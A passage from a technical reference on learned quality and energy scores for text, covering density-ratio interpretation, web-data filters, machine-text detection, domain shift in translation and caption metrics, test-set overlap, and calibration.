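which falls to zero once the human text $x^+$ has an energy at least 1 below that of the machine text $x^-$. Both texts continue the same passage, so this loss never compares energies across passages. The other was the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, which pushes all human text below zero and all machine text above it, whatever the passage. The results were similar, although the researchers consider the common scale harder to learn.

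Unknown constants are harmless if the model assigns energies to a document's possible ratings. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent energy-based reward models that predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, to capture uncertainty in human preferences. One way to build such a model is to let $x$ be the document and $y$ its rating. If the energies of the ratings 1 to 5 for a judgment are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, then $Z(x)$ has only five terms, and the model gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.54. Adding 10 to all five energies leaves that probability unchanged.

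Such a model can represent uncertainty about a document by spreading the probability more evenly. This is useful, but the loss rewards an accurate spread only on documents like those in training. It does not ensure that the spread widens when a model trained on science news scores a court judgment.

### Why a contrast-trained energy is a density ratio

Many energy models are trained like the reference-set classifiers, to separate a favoured set of documents, which should get low energies, from a contrast set. If the two sets are the same size, the energy that training converges to is easy to derive.

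Let $p_+(x)$ be the density of document $x$ in the favoured set, meaning how common such a document is there, and let $p_-(x)$ be its density in the contrast set. The model treats $\sigma(-E(x))$ as the probability that the document came from the favoured set, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Apart from a factor of one half, document $x$ contributes this to the average cross-entropy loss:

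$$\ell(x) = -p_+(x)\log \sigma(-E(x)) - p_-(x)\log\big(1 - \sigma(-E(x))\big)$$

Write $h = -E(x)$. The slope of the contribution with respect to $h$ is

$$-p_+(x)\big(1 - \sigma(h)\big) + p_-(x)\,\sigma(h)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\sigma(h) = p_+/(p_+ + p_-)$, which is the classifier score from the beginning of this reference. Solving for the energy gives

$$E(x) = -\log \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}$$

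An ideally trained energy is therefore minus the log of the density ratio. An energy of zero means the document is equally common in both sets. If the contrast set is ten times as large as the favoured set, every energy rises by $\log 10$, or 2.3, and the ranking stays the same.

A document can rank high by this measure even if it is rare in the favoured set:

| Document | Favoured density | Contrast density | Ratio | Energy | Classifier score |
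|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 | −1.39 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 20 | −3.00 | 0.95 |

An energy score measures how strongly a document suggests the favoured set over the contrast set, not how typical it is of the favoured set. If document A is 20 times as common as document B in the favoured set but 100 times as common in the contrast set, B gets the better score. For example, the favoured set might be prize-winning science articles and the contrast set ordinary ones. A could be a short report of a drug trial, which is common in both sets. B could be an article built around one long worked example, which is rare among the prize winners but almost unknown elsewhere.

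Anyone who knows the contrast density can recover the favoured density from the energy, since $\log p_+(x) = \log p_-(x) - E(x)$. This is possible when a language model wrote the contrast documents, because the model can compute the probability of its own text. Nobody knows the density of ordinary web pages, so the user of a web-page filter has only the ratio.

Adding energies from different models is a natural way to combine requirements. A publisher that wants judgments to be clear and novel could add a clarity energy to a novelty energy. Dai and Du point out that how well this works depends partly on the energies' relative scales. If clarity energies range from −10 to 10 and novelty energies from −1 to 1, the sum mostly reflects clarity.

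If a document $x$ appears in neither set, then $p_+(x)$ and $p_-(x)$ are both zero, and $\ell(x)$ is zero for any finite energy. The data don't constrain the energy the model assigns to $x$, so that energy depends on how the network extrapolates.

Consider a model with a single feature, whose values follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each set. The mean is 1 in the favoured set and 0 in the contrast set. The log density ratio at feature value $t$ is then

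$$-\frac{(t-1)^2}{2} + \frac{t^2}{2} = t - \frac{1}{2}$$

Nearly all training documents have values between −3 and 4. If a court judgment has a value of 8, the model will give it an energy of −7.5 and a classifier score above 0.999. A curve that followed the line up to 4 and then turned sharply down would fit the training documents just as well, but might give the judgment a classifier score below 0.001. Extreme energies can therefore occur at values where there is little or no training data.

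### What a quality filter selects

Nait Saada and colleagues studied the consequences for web filters that learn from a reference set of good text. They took RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, and trained a separate classifier for each of several reference sets, including OpenOrca (instructions with machine-written answers), KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich text) and OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages). Each classifier was a logistic regression on an encoder's vector for the document. They then trained language models with 350 million parameters on the highest-scoring fraction of the web collection, varying the size of that fraction.

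Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science questions mentioned earlier, although with OpenWebMath accuracy fell again when the filter was very strict. With most reference sets, the language models got better at predicting the reference text only up to a point and then got worse. They should have kept improving if stricter filtering had kept making the selected pages more like the reference set. The exception was the classifier that used ARC-Easy itself as its reference set. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

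The density ratio explains this. A filter that keeps only documents with a ratio of at least 10 would reject document A in the table above and keep B, although A is far more common in the reference set. The filter thus discards some documents of a kind common in the reference set, along with most ordinary pages. Nait Saada and colleagues call this implicit filtering, and they tested it by sorting KnowledgePile's documents into ten groups by classifier score. As the web filter became stricter, the language models predicted the highest-scoring group increasingly well and the lowest-scoring group much worse. The highest-scoring groups were also closer to ARC-Easy in the encoder's representation, which helps explain why benchmark results rose.

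The researchers suggest that reference documents resembling ordinary web text are probably the poorer ones, since the web contains so much noise. This is plausible for removing spam and broken pages but much less convincing for judging clarity. Ordinary people write plainly, so a plainly written explanation may resemble ordinary text.

They also report that training on filtered data can beat training on the reference material itself. They used an OpenOrca classifier to select the top 20 percent of the web collection and used this selection as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They then trained another classifier with this set as its reference, and a model trained on the top 1 percent by the new scores reached 53.8 percent. The gain is less surprising because the second selection was also far stricter.

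A further experiment looked for a general ordering by quality. If one set of text is cleaner than another, a language model trained on the cleaner set might predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text, because clean data are easier to learn from. The researchers first checked this with text they had damaged by shuffling the words in a varying share of documents. With a few exceptions, training on less damaged text did help on more damaged text. They found no such pattern when they sorted documents by classifier score. When they split the web pages into separate bands by score, models trained on a middle band did better on the top 5 percent than models trained on the top 5 percent. The same was true of the bottom 30 percent. The bands had a partial order, but it didn't run from high scores to low.

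This is good evidence that the score doesn't measure cleanliness the way the amount of shuffling does. It is weaker evidence about quality as readers understand it, because a model trained on a narrow collection of excellent legal essays might predict forum posts poorly, and a middle band may do well simply because it is more varied. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. Consistent with this, they found that the classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose texts are shorter than typical web pages, learned to favour short documents, while the one trained on KnowledgePile did not.

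### When damaged text looks better than real text

Older work on telling human from machine text shows how such an energy behaves on unfamiliar material. In 2019 and 2020, Bakhtin and colleagues took 160-token passages from novels, news and Wikipedia, and had a language model rewrite the first or last 20 or 40 tokens. They trained an energy model to give the original passages low energies and the altered ones high energies. On new passages from the same source, it classified 91.7 percent correctly for novels, 88.4 percent for news and 76.4 percent for Wikipedia, where guessing would give 50 percent.

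The energy model needed the contrast to separate the two kinds of passage. When the researchers used the language model's own probabilities instead, they got only 57.1, 50.8 and 50.5 percent. A text's probability is a different quantity from its density ratio, and only the ratio was much use here.

The energies held up fairly well when the machine text came from a new kind of language model. On Wikipedia, an energy model trained against a small transformer, the standard type of language model, scored 87.9 percent on that transformer's text and 86.5 percent on text from an older convolutional model. An energy model trained against the convolutional model dropped more, from 92.9 percent on that model's text to 81.2 percent on the transformer's.

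Energy models did worse on text from new sources. One trained on novels was 91.7 percent accurate on novels, but 63.5 percent on news and 59.1 percent on Wikipedia. One trained on news was 60.6 percent accurate on novels. Training on all three sources restored accuracy to 90.4 percent on novels, 88.5 percent on news and 80.9 percent on Wikipedia. This is encouraging for a team that can collect training documents from every genre it expects to score, but it doesn't show that the model will work on a genre missing from its training data.

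In a harder test, the researchers applied a larger model trained on all three sources to web pages and to text by GPT-2, so both the subject matter and the generator were new. When GPT-2 sampled only from the most likely next tokens, accuracy ranged from 79 to 93 percent, depending on GPT-2's size. When it sampled from all tokens, accuracy fell to between 55 and 66 percent. A simple word-count method trained on examples of the same text did better in every case.

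The most revealing experiment used damaged text. The researchers replaced words in real Wikipedia passages or swapped neighbouring words. A language model found the damaged passages less probable, as it should. But their energies fell, and in this work low energy means human text, so the energy model took damaged passages to be more human than undamaged ones. Blocks of random text also got lower energies than real text. (Signs need checking from paper to paper, because some researchers report minus the energy as the score.)

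Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the regularities of machine text, not human text. The loss treats the two kinds of text symmetrically, so a model can succeed by recognising either one, and machine text is easier to recognise. The model then gives low energy to any text without the marks of the generator used in training. Damaging a passage also changed its energy only when the damage was near the beginning or end, where the machine text had been in training.

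They argue that this matters little for their purpose, which was to improve a language model. Their full model multiplies two factors:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(x)\, e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability. Suppose that scrambling a passage lowers its log-probability under the language model from −120 to −200 and its energy from −1 to −4. Leaving out the constant, the combined log-probability still falls from −119 to −196, so the combined model rejects the scrambled passage. The argument is sound for the combined model, but a dimension model normally uses its energy alone, without a language model to reject scrambled text.

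A clarity model could fail in the same way. Suppose a team trains an energy function to separate clear science articles from badly written press releases. The model might learn to recognise the slogans and padded quotations of press releases. A court judgment has neither, so it could get an excellent energy score even if no one could follow it.

### How the contrast set determines the meaning

Dai and Du say that a good contrast set must cover every kind of document in the favoured set and should closely resemble that set. If the two sets are easy to tell apart, the classifier succeeds without learning much about the favoured documents. For example, a model trained to separate clear science articles from random web pages could do very well just by recognising science.

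Rezaee and colleagues show how much the contrast can matter. Their energy model scores how well a response fits its prompt. They trained three versions on responses from the language model GPT-4o mini. The first learned to rate these responses above those written by people or other language models. The second learned to rate matching pieces of a prompt and response above pieces from different conversations. The third combined both contrasts, with 90 percent of the weight on the mismatched pieces.

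The researchers then tested whether each version could tell the text in a prompt that had led to a given response from a distractor on the same topic. Over 500 cases, the version trained on differences between authors chose correctly 57.2 percent of the time, little better than chance. The version trained on mismatched pieces reached 84.2 percent, and the combined version 95.4 percent. A language model wrote the distractors, so the percentages might differ with distractors written by people. Still, all three energies were supposed to measure how well a prompt and a response fit together, but the one trained on differences between authors mainly measured style.

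### Ranking scientific hypotheses by energy

An ordinary language model can also supply an energy without training on the dimension. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal tested this in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (August 2026), using 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. Each paper came with a summary of the background, the research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, only one of which was the paper's own. Seven open language models with 1 to 20 billion parameters read the background, the question and one candidate at a time.

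The researchers computed two energies from each reading. At every position $t$, a language model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a number $z_t[v]$, called a logit. The usual measure of surprise at the actual token $x_t$ is its negative log-probability:

$$\ell_t = -z_t[x_t] + \log \sum_v e^{z_t[v]}$$

The other energy, which they call raw, is $-z_t[x_t]$. They averaged each measure over the tokens of the hypothesis and ranked the candidates from lowest to highest.

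Across all seven models and both measures, the paper's own hypothesis came first 33.0 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for random choice. GPT-5, a much larger model from August 2025, put it first in 16.6 percent of cases when it was shown all 16 candidates and told to rank them. The best result was 53.1 percent, from the raw energy of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study. But that was the highest of 14 combinations of model and measure, and the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

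The margin of error is under 3 points, so luck in the choice of papers can't explain much of that lead. But nobody could have chosen the combination in advance. Raw energy from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, put the right hypothesis first only 13.5 percent of the time, while negative log-probability did so 27.8 to 36.8 percent of the time across all seven models.

This difference may come from constants that training leaves undetermined. Language models learn from normalised probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit at a position changes the raw energy but not the model's predictions or its training loss. The constant can vary with the preceding words, which differ between hypotheses, so it may not cancel when their energies are compared. Including these constants apparently helped in Llama's case, and Rajwal and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. They suspect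 that Gemma 2 does badly because it compresses its logits. All seven models agreed on the right hypothesis for 167 papers under negative log-probability, but for only 3 under the raw energy.

The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline figures. The researchers used one judge and one prompt, in which they told GPT-5 to rank all 16 candidates but return only the top five. They report that the right hypothesis beat a competing one in only 37.4 percent of GPT-5's comparisons, which is worse than random ordering, but they counted the right hypothesis as last whenever GPT-5 left it out of the top five. Giving it an average place among the 11 unranked candidates instead would raise the figure to about 57 percent. GPT-5 included the right hypothesis in its top five 41.7 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent by chance. It therefore did no worse than chance,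 though it still did worse than most of the energies.

It is also unclear how much the energies' success depends on scientific merit. Experts wrote the correct hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that these may simply read better than the wrong ones. If the wrong candidates came from a different process, differences in wording could also separate them from the right one. A candidate could also get a low energy by repeating phrases from the background, because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict.

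Memorisation of the published papers is a less likely explanation, because the papers date from 2024 or later and the training data for the two Llama models with the best raw energies ended in December 2023. But a hypothesis can be familiar without being memorised if it follows the usual pattern of ideas in its field.

One useful control would be to have a single writer put all 16 candidates into the same style before scoring them. Another would be to compute each hypothesis's probability without the background and subtract:

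$$\log p(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{background}) - \log p(\text{hypothesis})$$

This log ratio removes some of the advantage of fluent wording, although it still rewards a candidate for repeating the background.

Familiarity is a particular problem when the score is meant to measure novelty. Rajwal and colleagues criticise language-model judges for favouring conventional ideas, but a low energy in their study means that a language model found the words easy to predict from earlier work. They show that this can help identify the hypothesis a paper actually pursued. A team that used the same energy to rank hypotheses by originality might well get the order reversed.

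## How scores change in unfamiliar domains and languages

When a team applies a dimension model to a new domain, meaning a new subject, genre or source of text, the scores can go wrong in two ways. The model may rank documents within the new domain incorrectly, so that clear court judgments no longer outscore obscure ones. It may also score the whole domain too high or too low, so that an equally clear judgment and news article get different scores. The first error makes any selection from the new domain unreliable, while the second matters only when someone compares the two domains or applies one threshold to both.

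### How one cue can cause both problems

Suppose that clear science articles tend to have short sentences, and that the clarity model has learned to reward clarity, $C$, and shortness of sentences, $Z$, in equal measure:

$$S = C + Z$$

If $C$ and $Z$ each have variance 1 within a domain and correlate at $\rho$ there, the correlation between score and clarity is

$$\mathrm{corr}(S,C) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

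In science news, where $\rho$ might be 0.8, this gives a correlation of 0.95, and a check on new science articles would find little wrong. In court judgments, sentence length may have nothing to do with clarity. A judge may need a long sentence to state a rule with its exceptions, and a terse order may give no reasons at all. With $\rho$ at 0, the correlation falls to 0.71. If clearer judgments tend to have longer sentences, and $\rho$ is −0.5, it falls to 0.5.

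The level of the scores depends on the average of $Z$. If long sentences in judgments lower that average by 1.5, judgments as a group lose 1.5 points for a reason unrelated to their clarity. This can happen even if $\rho$ stays at 0.8 and the scores still rank judgments very well against each other. The average can also stay the same while the ranking becomes useless.

A team can't easily avoid such a cue by choosing the model that does best on science news, because models with and without it fit the ratings there about equally well. Whether a model learns the cue may depend on its random starting weights or on when training stops. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, using Pearl, a model that scores image captions. They measured its agreement with human ratings after each pass over the training data, on a scale where 100 is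 perfect. The versions from a single training run differed by at most half a point on the validation data, which developers use to choose which version to keep, but by up to 5 points on an older set of captions that shared nothing with the training data.

Long documents create a further problem if the encoder accepts only about 512 tokens and the team cuts off the rest. Suppose that a document's clarity is the average clarity of its $n$ segments, and that the clarity of any two segments correlates at $r$. Even a model that scored the first segment perfectly would correlate with the clarity of the whole document at only

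$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

With $r$ at 0.5, this is 0.87 for a news article of two segments and 0.72 for a judgment of 24. The real figure for judgments would probably be lower, because the opening often consists of the names of the parties, the lawyers and the earlier hearings, which look much the same in every judgment.

### Comparing agreement across domains

Translation metrics are a good place to look for these effects because researchers have tested them against human ratings for many years. They score a machine translation, usually by comparing it with a human reference translation. Many metrics are trained on ratings that WMT, an annual machine translation conference, collects for its competitions. These competitions often reuse the same domains, such as news. In 2022 the organisers described the trained metrics as robust to different domains.

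Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, suspected that fine-tuned metrics had succeeded partly because the test material was familiar. They had linguists with medical experience mark the errors in translations of biomedical abstracts, and obtained about 25,000 ratings across 11 language directions. The abstracts shared less vocabulary with the WMT domains than those domains shared with one another.

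The obvious next step would be to compare a metric's correlation with human ratings in the two domains. However, this comparison is misleading because the correlation also depends on the translations in each test set. If a score equals true quality plus an independent error with variance 1, its correlation with quality is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+1}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of quality. This is 0.89 when $V$ is 4 and 0.45 when $V$ is 0.25, although the metric's errors are the same size in both cases. The two domains did differ in this way. Raters found no errors in 72 percent of the biomedical segments, compared with 45 percent of the WMT segments, but the errors they did find in biomedical text were more serious.

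Easy cases can also dominate a correlation. Zhang and colleagues show that a common version of Kendall's coefficient splits exactly into two parts when many items have the lowest possible rating:

$$\tau = w_1(2A-1) + w_2\,\tau_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $A$ is the probability that a metric scores an acceptable caption above one with the lowest rating, and $\tau_{\text{rest}}$ is its agreement with people about the order of the acceptable captions. The weights depend only on the mix of ratings. One of the test sets comes from Polaris, a collection of 131,020 human ratings of captions that Wada, Kaneda and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Polos*, another captioning metric. About 24 percent of the ratings in this test set are the lowest of five, which makes the weights roughly 0.45 for the $A$ term and 0.55 for $\tau_{\text{rest}}$. Recent metrics reach an $A$ of about 0.96. A metric with that $A$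 would still score 0.42 if it ordered the acceptable captions at random, and the best metric on this test set gets about 70 percent of its total from the $A$ term.

The legal publisher's result could be inflated in the same way. If its test sample included blank forms and badly scanned pages, the clarity model might reach a respectable rank agreement just by ranking them last. The publisher already knows it doesn't want such pages in a casebook, so it should also compute the agreement without them.

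To allow for differences between test sets, Zouhar and colleagues used surface metrics as a baseline. These metrics apply a fixed formula to the words or characters that a translation shares with the reference, so they have no training domain. If a trained metric's lead over them shrinks in biomedical text, the reason is presumably that the domain is unfamiliar to it. The averages below come from their published scores:

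| Type of metric | Kendall coefficient, WMT | Kendall coefficient, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Three surface metrics (BLEU, chrF and TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| Three metrics that use a language or translation model but no human ratings | 0.184 | 0.245 |
| Seven metrics trained on human ratings | 0.286 | 0.220 |

The trained metrics' lead over the surface metrics fell from 0.145 to 0.051, while the metrics that use a model but no human ratings increased their lead over the surface metrics.

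This is suggestive, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. As a result, the trained metrics' lead shrank from 0.152 to 0.007 over BLEU, but only from 0.146 to 0.120 over TER. Zouhar and colleagues averaged three surface metrics to reduce this dependence, and they acknowledge that their conclusions rest on the assumption that domain doesn't affect surface metrics. They also commissioned new biomedical references and had translators correct them after a further check, which may have helped the metrics that rely most on the reference.

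GEMBA asks a large language model for a rating. Of its two versions, the one that did better on WMT fell from 0.280 to 0.159, a larger drop than that of most trained metrics. This result neither supports nor rules out the idea that training on WMT ratings causes these drops, because nobody outside the company that built the language model knows what text it learned from.

### What training on human ratings can cost

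Comparisons within a single domain avoid the need for a baseline. Zouhar and colleagues added biomedical ratings to the training of COMET, a widely used trained metric. Its correlation on biomedical text rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings, and to 0.328 with about 6,000. The original metric was therefore not ranking biomedical translations as well as it could have. The new training and test ratings came from the same collection, so part of the improvement may have come from learning these raters' habits and the typical errors of these translation systems. That would still help a team that wants to use a model in one new domain.

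The researchers also looked for the point in training at which the problem arose. COMET's correlation on biomedical text stayed below the WMT figure throughout. It rose quickly at the start and didn't drop sharply with further training on WMT ratings.

Further training the encoder on biomedical text improved BERTScore, a metric that compares texts directly in the encoder's representation, but not COMET, which learns a scoring head on top of the same encoder. This suggests that further training the clarity model's encoder on legal text may not be enough, because the head would still use the features that predicted clarity ratings in science news.

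Xu, Qian and colleagues (2023) make an even more direct comparison in *SESCORE2*. They first trained a metric without human ratings. They took ordinary sentences, inserted up to five mistakes into each by borrowing words from similar sentences, and used a language model to judge whether each mistake was minor or serious. The metric learned to predict the resulting penalty. They then trained a copy further on human ratings of news translations (350,000 for English and 59,000 for German) and tested both versions on news and on TED talks, which are less formal.

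The extra training raised the Kendall coefficient on news from 0.287 to 0.312 but lowered it on TED talks from 0.265 to 0.229. Both versions scored the same talks, so a difference between test sets can't explain the fall. Differences between raters are also unlikely to explain it. The training ratings came from an older, simpler procedure than the test ratings, but this was true for both tests, and only the result on talks got worse. The result covers just two translation directions and one pair of domains. Still, a developer who looked only at the news result would have chosen the version that was worse on talks.

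A trained metric can get much worse in a new domain and still be the best one available, so these losses don't imply that teams should avoid human ratings or prefer cruder metrics. On the same TED talks, BLEU reached only 0.103, well below even the version of SEScore2 with the extra training. In biomedical text, the best single metric was a version of COMET.

More recent results are less favourable to trained metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared metrics on 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai. The top metrics for scoring individual translated segments were chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, none of which had been trained on human ratings. They outranked trained metrics that had done well in earlier years. Metrics based on large language models were best at ranking whole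 translation systems. Each system's score is an average over many segments, so much of the error can cancel out.

Several things changed at once, so this isn't clean evidence about unfamiliar domains. The organisers chose longer, more difficult texts in a wider variety of languages, and large language models produced much of the translation. The organisers also collected human ratings only for the half of the texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. This may have favoured chrF by excluding texts on which it could barely distinguish the translations. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. Separate tests designed to expose weaknesses found that metrics agreed poorly with people in languages with little training data.

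Combining several domains in one test can hide a model's failure to rank documents correctly within each domain. Suppose that, of two equally large domains, one averages 2 points higher in both quality and score, and that quality and score each have variance 1 within a domain. Even if the scores are unrelated to quality within both domains, the correlation over all the documents is 0.5. Combining domains can also make a good model look poor if its scores are shifted up or down in one of them. If score and quality correlate at 0.8 within each domain, with the same variances, and the two domains are equally good but one scores 2 points higher on average, the overall correlation is only 0.57.

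*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing each domain separately. It doesn't do this with the 2023 WMT ratings, because there were too few in each domain for a robust analysis. The official rankings that year also combined all the domains.

### When the new test set is partly old

A model may also appear to perform well on a new collection because some of that collection was in its training data. Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often build a new collection partly out of an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues examined three successive collections of caption ratings, each released with its own metric: Polaris with Polos, Nebula with DENEB, and Spica with Pearl. They compared images by their pixels because file names had changed between collections.

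The Spica training set contained 68.4 percent of the ratings in the Polaris test set. The average human rating was identical for 96.7 percent of the image-caption pairs that appeared in both sets. Pearl had therefore trained on many of the correct answers to the Polaris test.

Retraining Pearl without the shared samples lowered its Kendall coefficient on the Polaris test from 61.3 to 57.6, out of a perfect 100. This drop alone doesn't prove memorisation, because the retrained model also had less data to learn from. The researchers therefore compared results on different parts of the test set, and found that the original training set had given Pearl an advantage of 6.4 points on the shared samples but only 1.2 points on new images. When they instead removed an equal number of similar samples and kept the shared ones, the advantage on the shared samples remained, and there was none on new images.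 The advantage also grew with each pass over the training data, from 2.5 points to 10.4, as expected if the model was gradually memorising the answers.

DENEB, by contrast, gained less than a point from shared samples, although half of the Polaris test set was in its training data. One likely reason is that Nebula stores only the average rating for each caption, while Spica lists each rating separately, so Pearl saw a shared caption about six times in every pass. The gain also depends on the kind of model. When Zhang and colleagues trained simpler models on Spica, having seen the Polaris samples raised the score of a linear head on a frozen encoder by 2.1 points and that of a small neural network by 8.4 points. Counting duplicates is therefore not enough to tell how much they raised a particular model's result.

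The effect was large enough to change which metric looked best. The original Pearl would have come first on the Polaris test in almost every resampling of the images. After retraining without the shared samples, it came 12th among the metrics the researchers could rank. They stress that the papers introducing these metrics are not at fault, since each tested its own metric on sets that barely overlapped with that metric's training data. The problem arises when later researchers test a metric from one collection on another and treat the result as evidence that the metric generalises.

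The clarity team could easily make this mistake by testing its model on a second newspaper's science pages. Newspapers often print the same agency stories, sometimes under different headlines, so some of the "new" articles might already be in the training set. Comparing web addresses wouldn't reveal these duplicates, so the team would have to compare the texts and allow for small changes. Court judgments are unlikely to be among the science articles, but they may be in the large body of text on which the encoder was first trained. That overlap is much less of a concern, because the judgments would not have had clarity ratings attached.

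### Equal quality, unequal scores

A level that is the same across domains has a name in the theory of testing, measurement invariance. It means that documents of the same true quality get the same expected score whichever group they belong to. For the clarity model, this requires

$$E[S \mid D=d,\ \text{article}] = E[S \mid D=d,\ \text{judgment}]$$

at every level of clarity $d$, where $S$ is the score and $D$ is the dimension. The condition doesn't require the two groups to have the same average score. If judgments really are less clear than articles, an invariant model should give them lower scores on average.

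This is why a gap between domains is not, by itself, evidence of a fault. Someone who defends the clarity model could reasonably point out that judgments are notoriously hard to read. To find out whether this explains the gap, the publisher can have the same people rate articles and judgments for clarity, match documents with equal ratings, and compare their scores. Suppose the results look like this:

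| Criterion rating | Share of articles | Share of judgments | Average score, articles | Average score, judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Articles score 3.18 on average and judgments 1.98, a gap of 1.20. If judgments had the same mix of clarity ratings as articles but kept their own scores at each rating, they would average 2.28. Judgments' lower clarity therefore accounts for 0.30 of the gap, or a quarter. The other 0.90 arises because judgments score lower than articles with the same clarity rating. This difference grows from 0.7 to 1.0 as clarity rises, so adding the same constant to every judgment's score would not remove it completely.

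Errors in the ratings can produce a false shift, even when the model is perfectly invariant. Let $\mu_g$ be the average clarity of group $g$, and let $k$ be the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance within a group that comes from real differences in clarity. If clarity and rating errors are both normally distributed, documents with the rating $R$ have an average true clarity of

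$$E[D \mid R, g] = kR + (1-k)\mu_g$$

The formula pulls each document's estimated score towards the average of its own group. If articles are truly 1 point clearer than judgments on average and the reliability is 0.7, an article and a judgment that both got a 3 will differ in true clarity by 0.3. A model that measured clarity perfectly would score the article 0.3 higher, and the publisher might wrongly conclude that the model was biased against judgments. Averaging the ratings of three independent raters would raise the reliability to 0.875 and reduce the false shift to 0.125.

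Adding raters would not help if they all shared a prejudice. Suppose a team wants to know whether its clarity model underrates texts in a regional dialect. If the raters also find the dialect careless or uneducated, they will rate those texts low for clarity, and the matched comparison will not reveal the model's bias. It would be better to use raters who speak the dialect, or to test how well readers from the region understand each text.

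### School newspapers and translated pages

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) took the type of filter that GPT-3's developers had trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

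Here too, some of the gap between schools may reflect real differences in quality. A large school in a wealthy area may have a journalism teacher and student editors who make its articles better written. The researchers found that the filter's scores didn't match factual reliability or literary acclaim. This weakens the claim that the filter measures quality in general, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is undeserved. Measuring that would require having experienced teachers rate the articles without knowing where they came from, then comparing the filter's scores for articles with equal ratings.

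Translation makes it possible to compare scores across languages on the same documents. If translation preserves a page's educational value, every version should get the same score. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had three people rate each of 511 English web pages for educational value, using the FineWeb-Edu rubric. They then machine-translated the pages into 35 other European languages and scored the translations with small models trained on language-model ratings.

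The models ranked pages nearly as well in languages they had not been trained on. Models trained on all 35 languages had average rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.72 to 0.75. When the researchers trained a model only on languages from families other than the test language's, the average was 0.70, compared with 0.74 for training in the test language. Agreement was noticeably weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the encoder's training data included little text in those languages. In Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were absent from the scoring heads' training data, agreement was similar to that in the European languages.

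These correlations are probably higher than they would be on ordinary web pages. The researchers picked about 100 pages at each point of the scale from 0 to 4, so quality varied much more in the sample than on the web, where most pages score low. The test also provides little evidence about pages originally written in Irish or Thai, which may differ from translated English pages in subject and style. It changed only the language, while the publisher of a multilingual archive would face changes in both language and content.

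Rank correlation can't show whether scores are higher or lower overall in one language than in another. Comparing the average score of the same translated pages in each language would be an easy way to check, but Ali and colleagues focused on rank order, which they considered more relevant for selecting training text than agreement with a particular scale.

Score levels clearly differed depending on which language model had supplied the training ratings. They were highest with Gemma's ratings, lower with Mistral's and lowest with Llama's. Yet the three versions of the scoring model ranked documents very similarly, with correlations above 0.87. A fixed threshold of 3 would therefore select different amounts of text depending on which ratings were used in training. The same thing would happen if a team used one language model to rate its English training articles and another to rate its French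 ones. French articles might then appear better or worse only because their rater tended to give higher or lower scores.

Ali and colleagues dealt with this by setting each version's threshold at a fixed percentile of its own scores and keeping only the documents that passed all three. A team could also set each language's threshold at a fixed percentile, so that a shift in the overall level of a language's scores would not affect how many of its pages were kept. But this assumes that every language has the same share of good pages. If 30 percent of the English pages and 10 percent of the Irish pages are good, a team with a perfect ranking that kept the top 20 percent of each would still discard a third of the good English pages, and half of the Irish pages it kept would not be good.

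## Testing calibration on a new kind of document

A user can take a calibrated score at face value. If the score is a rating, documents that score $s$ must have an average label of $s$:

$$E[Y \mid S = s] = s$$

Here $S$ is the score and $Y$ is the label, such as a law teacher's criterion rating. If the score is a probability, $Y$ is 1 or 0, and the condition becomes

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p$$

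*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) explains that about 70 percent of the cases to which a model gives a probability of 70 percent should turn out positive. Both conditions refer to a particular collection of documents, so the same model can meet them on science news and fail them on court judgments.

Suppose the clarity team converts its ratings into the probability that a rater would call a document clear. The legal publisher takes 100 court judgments that scored 0.7, and law teachers call 45 of them clear. If 0.7 were the right probability, the number called clear would vary around 70 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or 4.6. A result of 45 is more than five standard deviations too low for chance to be a plausible explanation. With only ten judgments, five clear ones would have been unremarkable. The score is too high by about 0.25,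 with a margin of error of 0.10. This result applies only to judgments that score 0.7, and a score of 0.3 might still be accurate.

### Measuring the error

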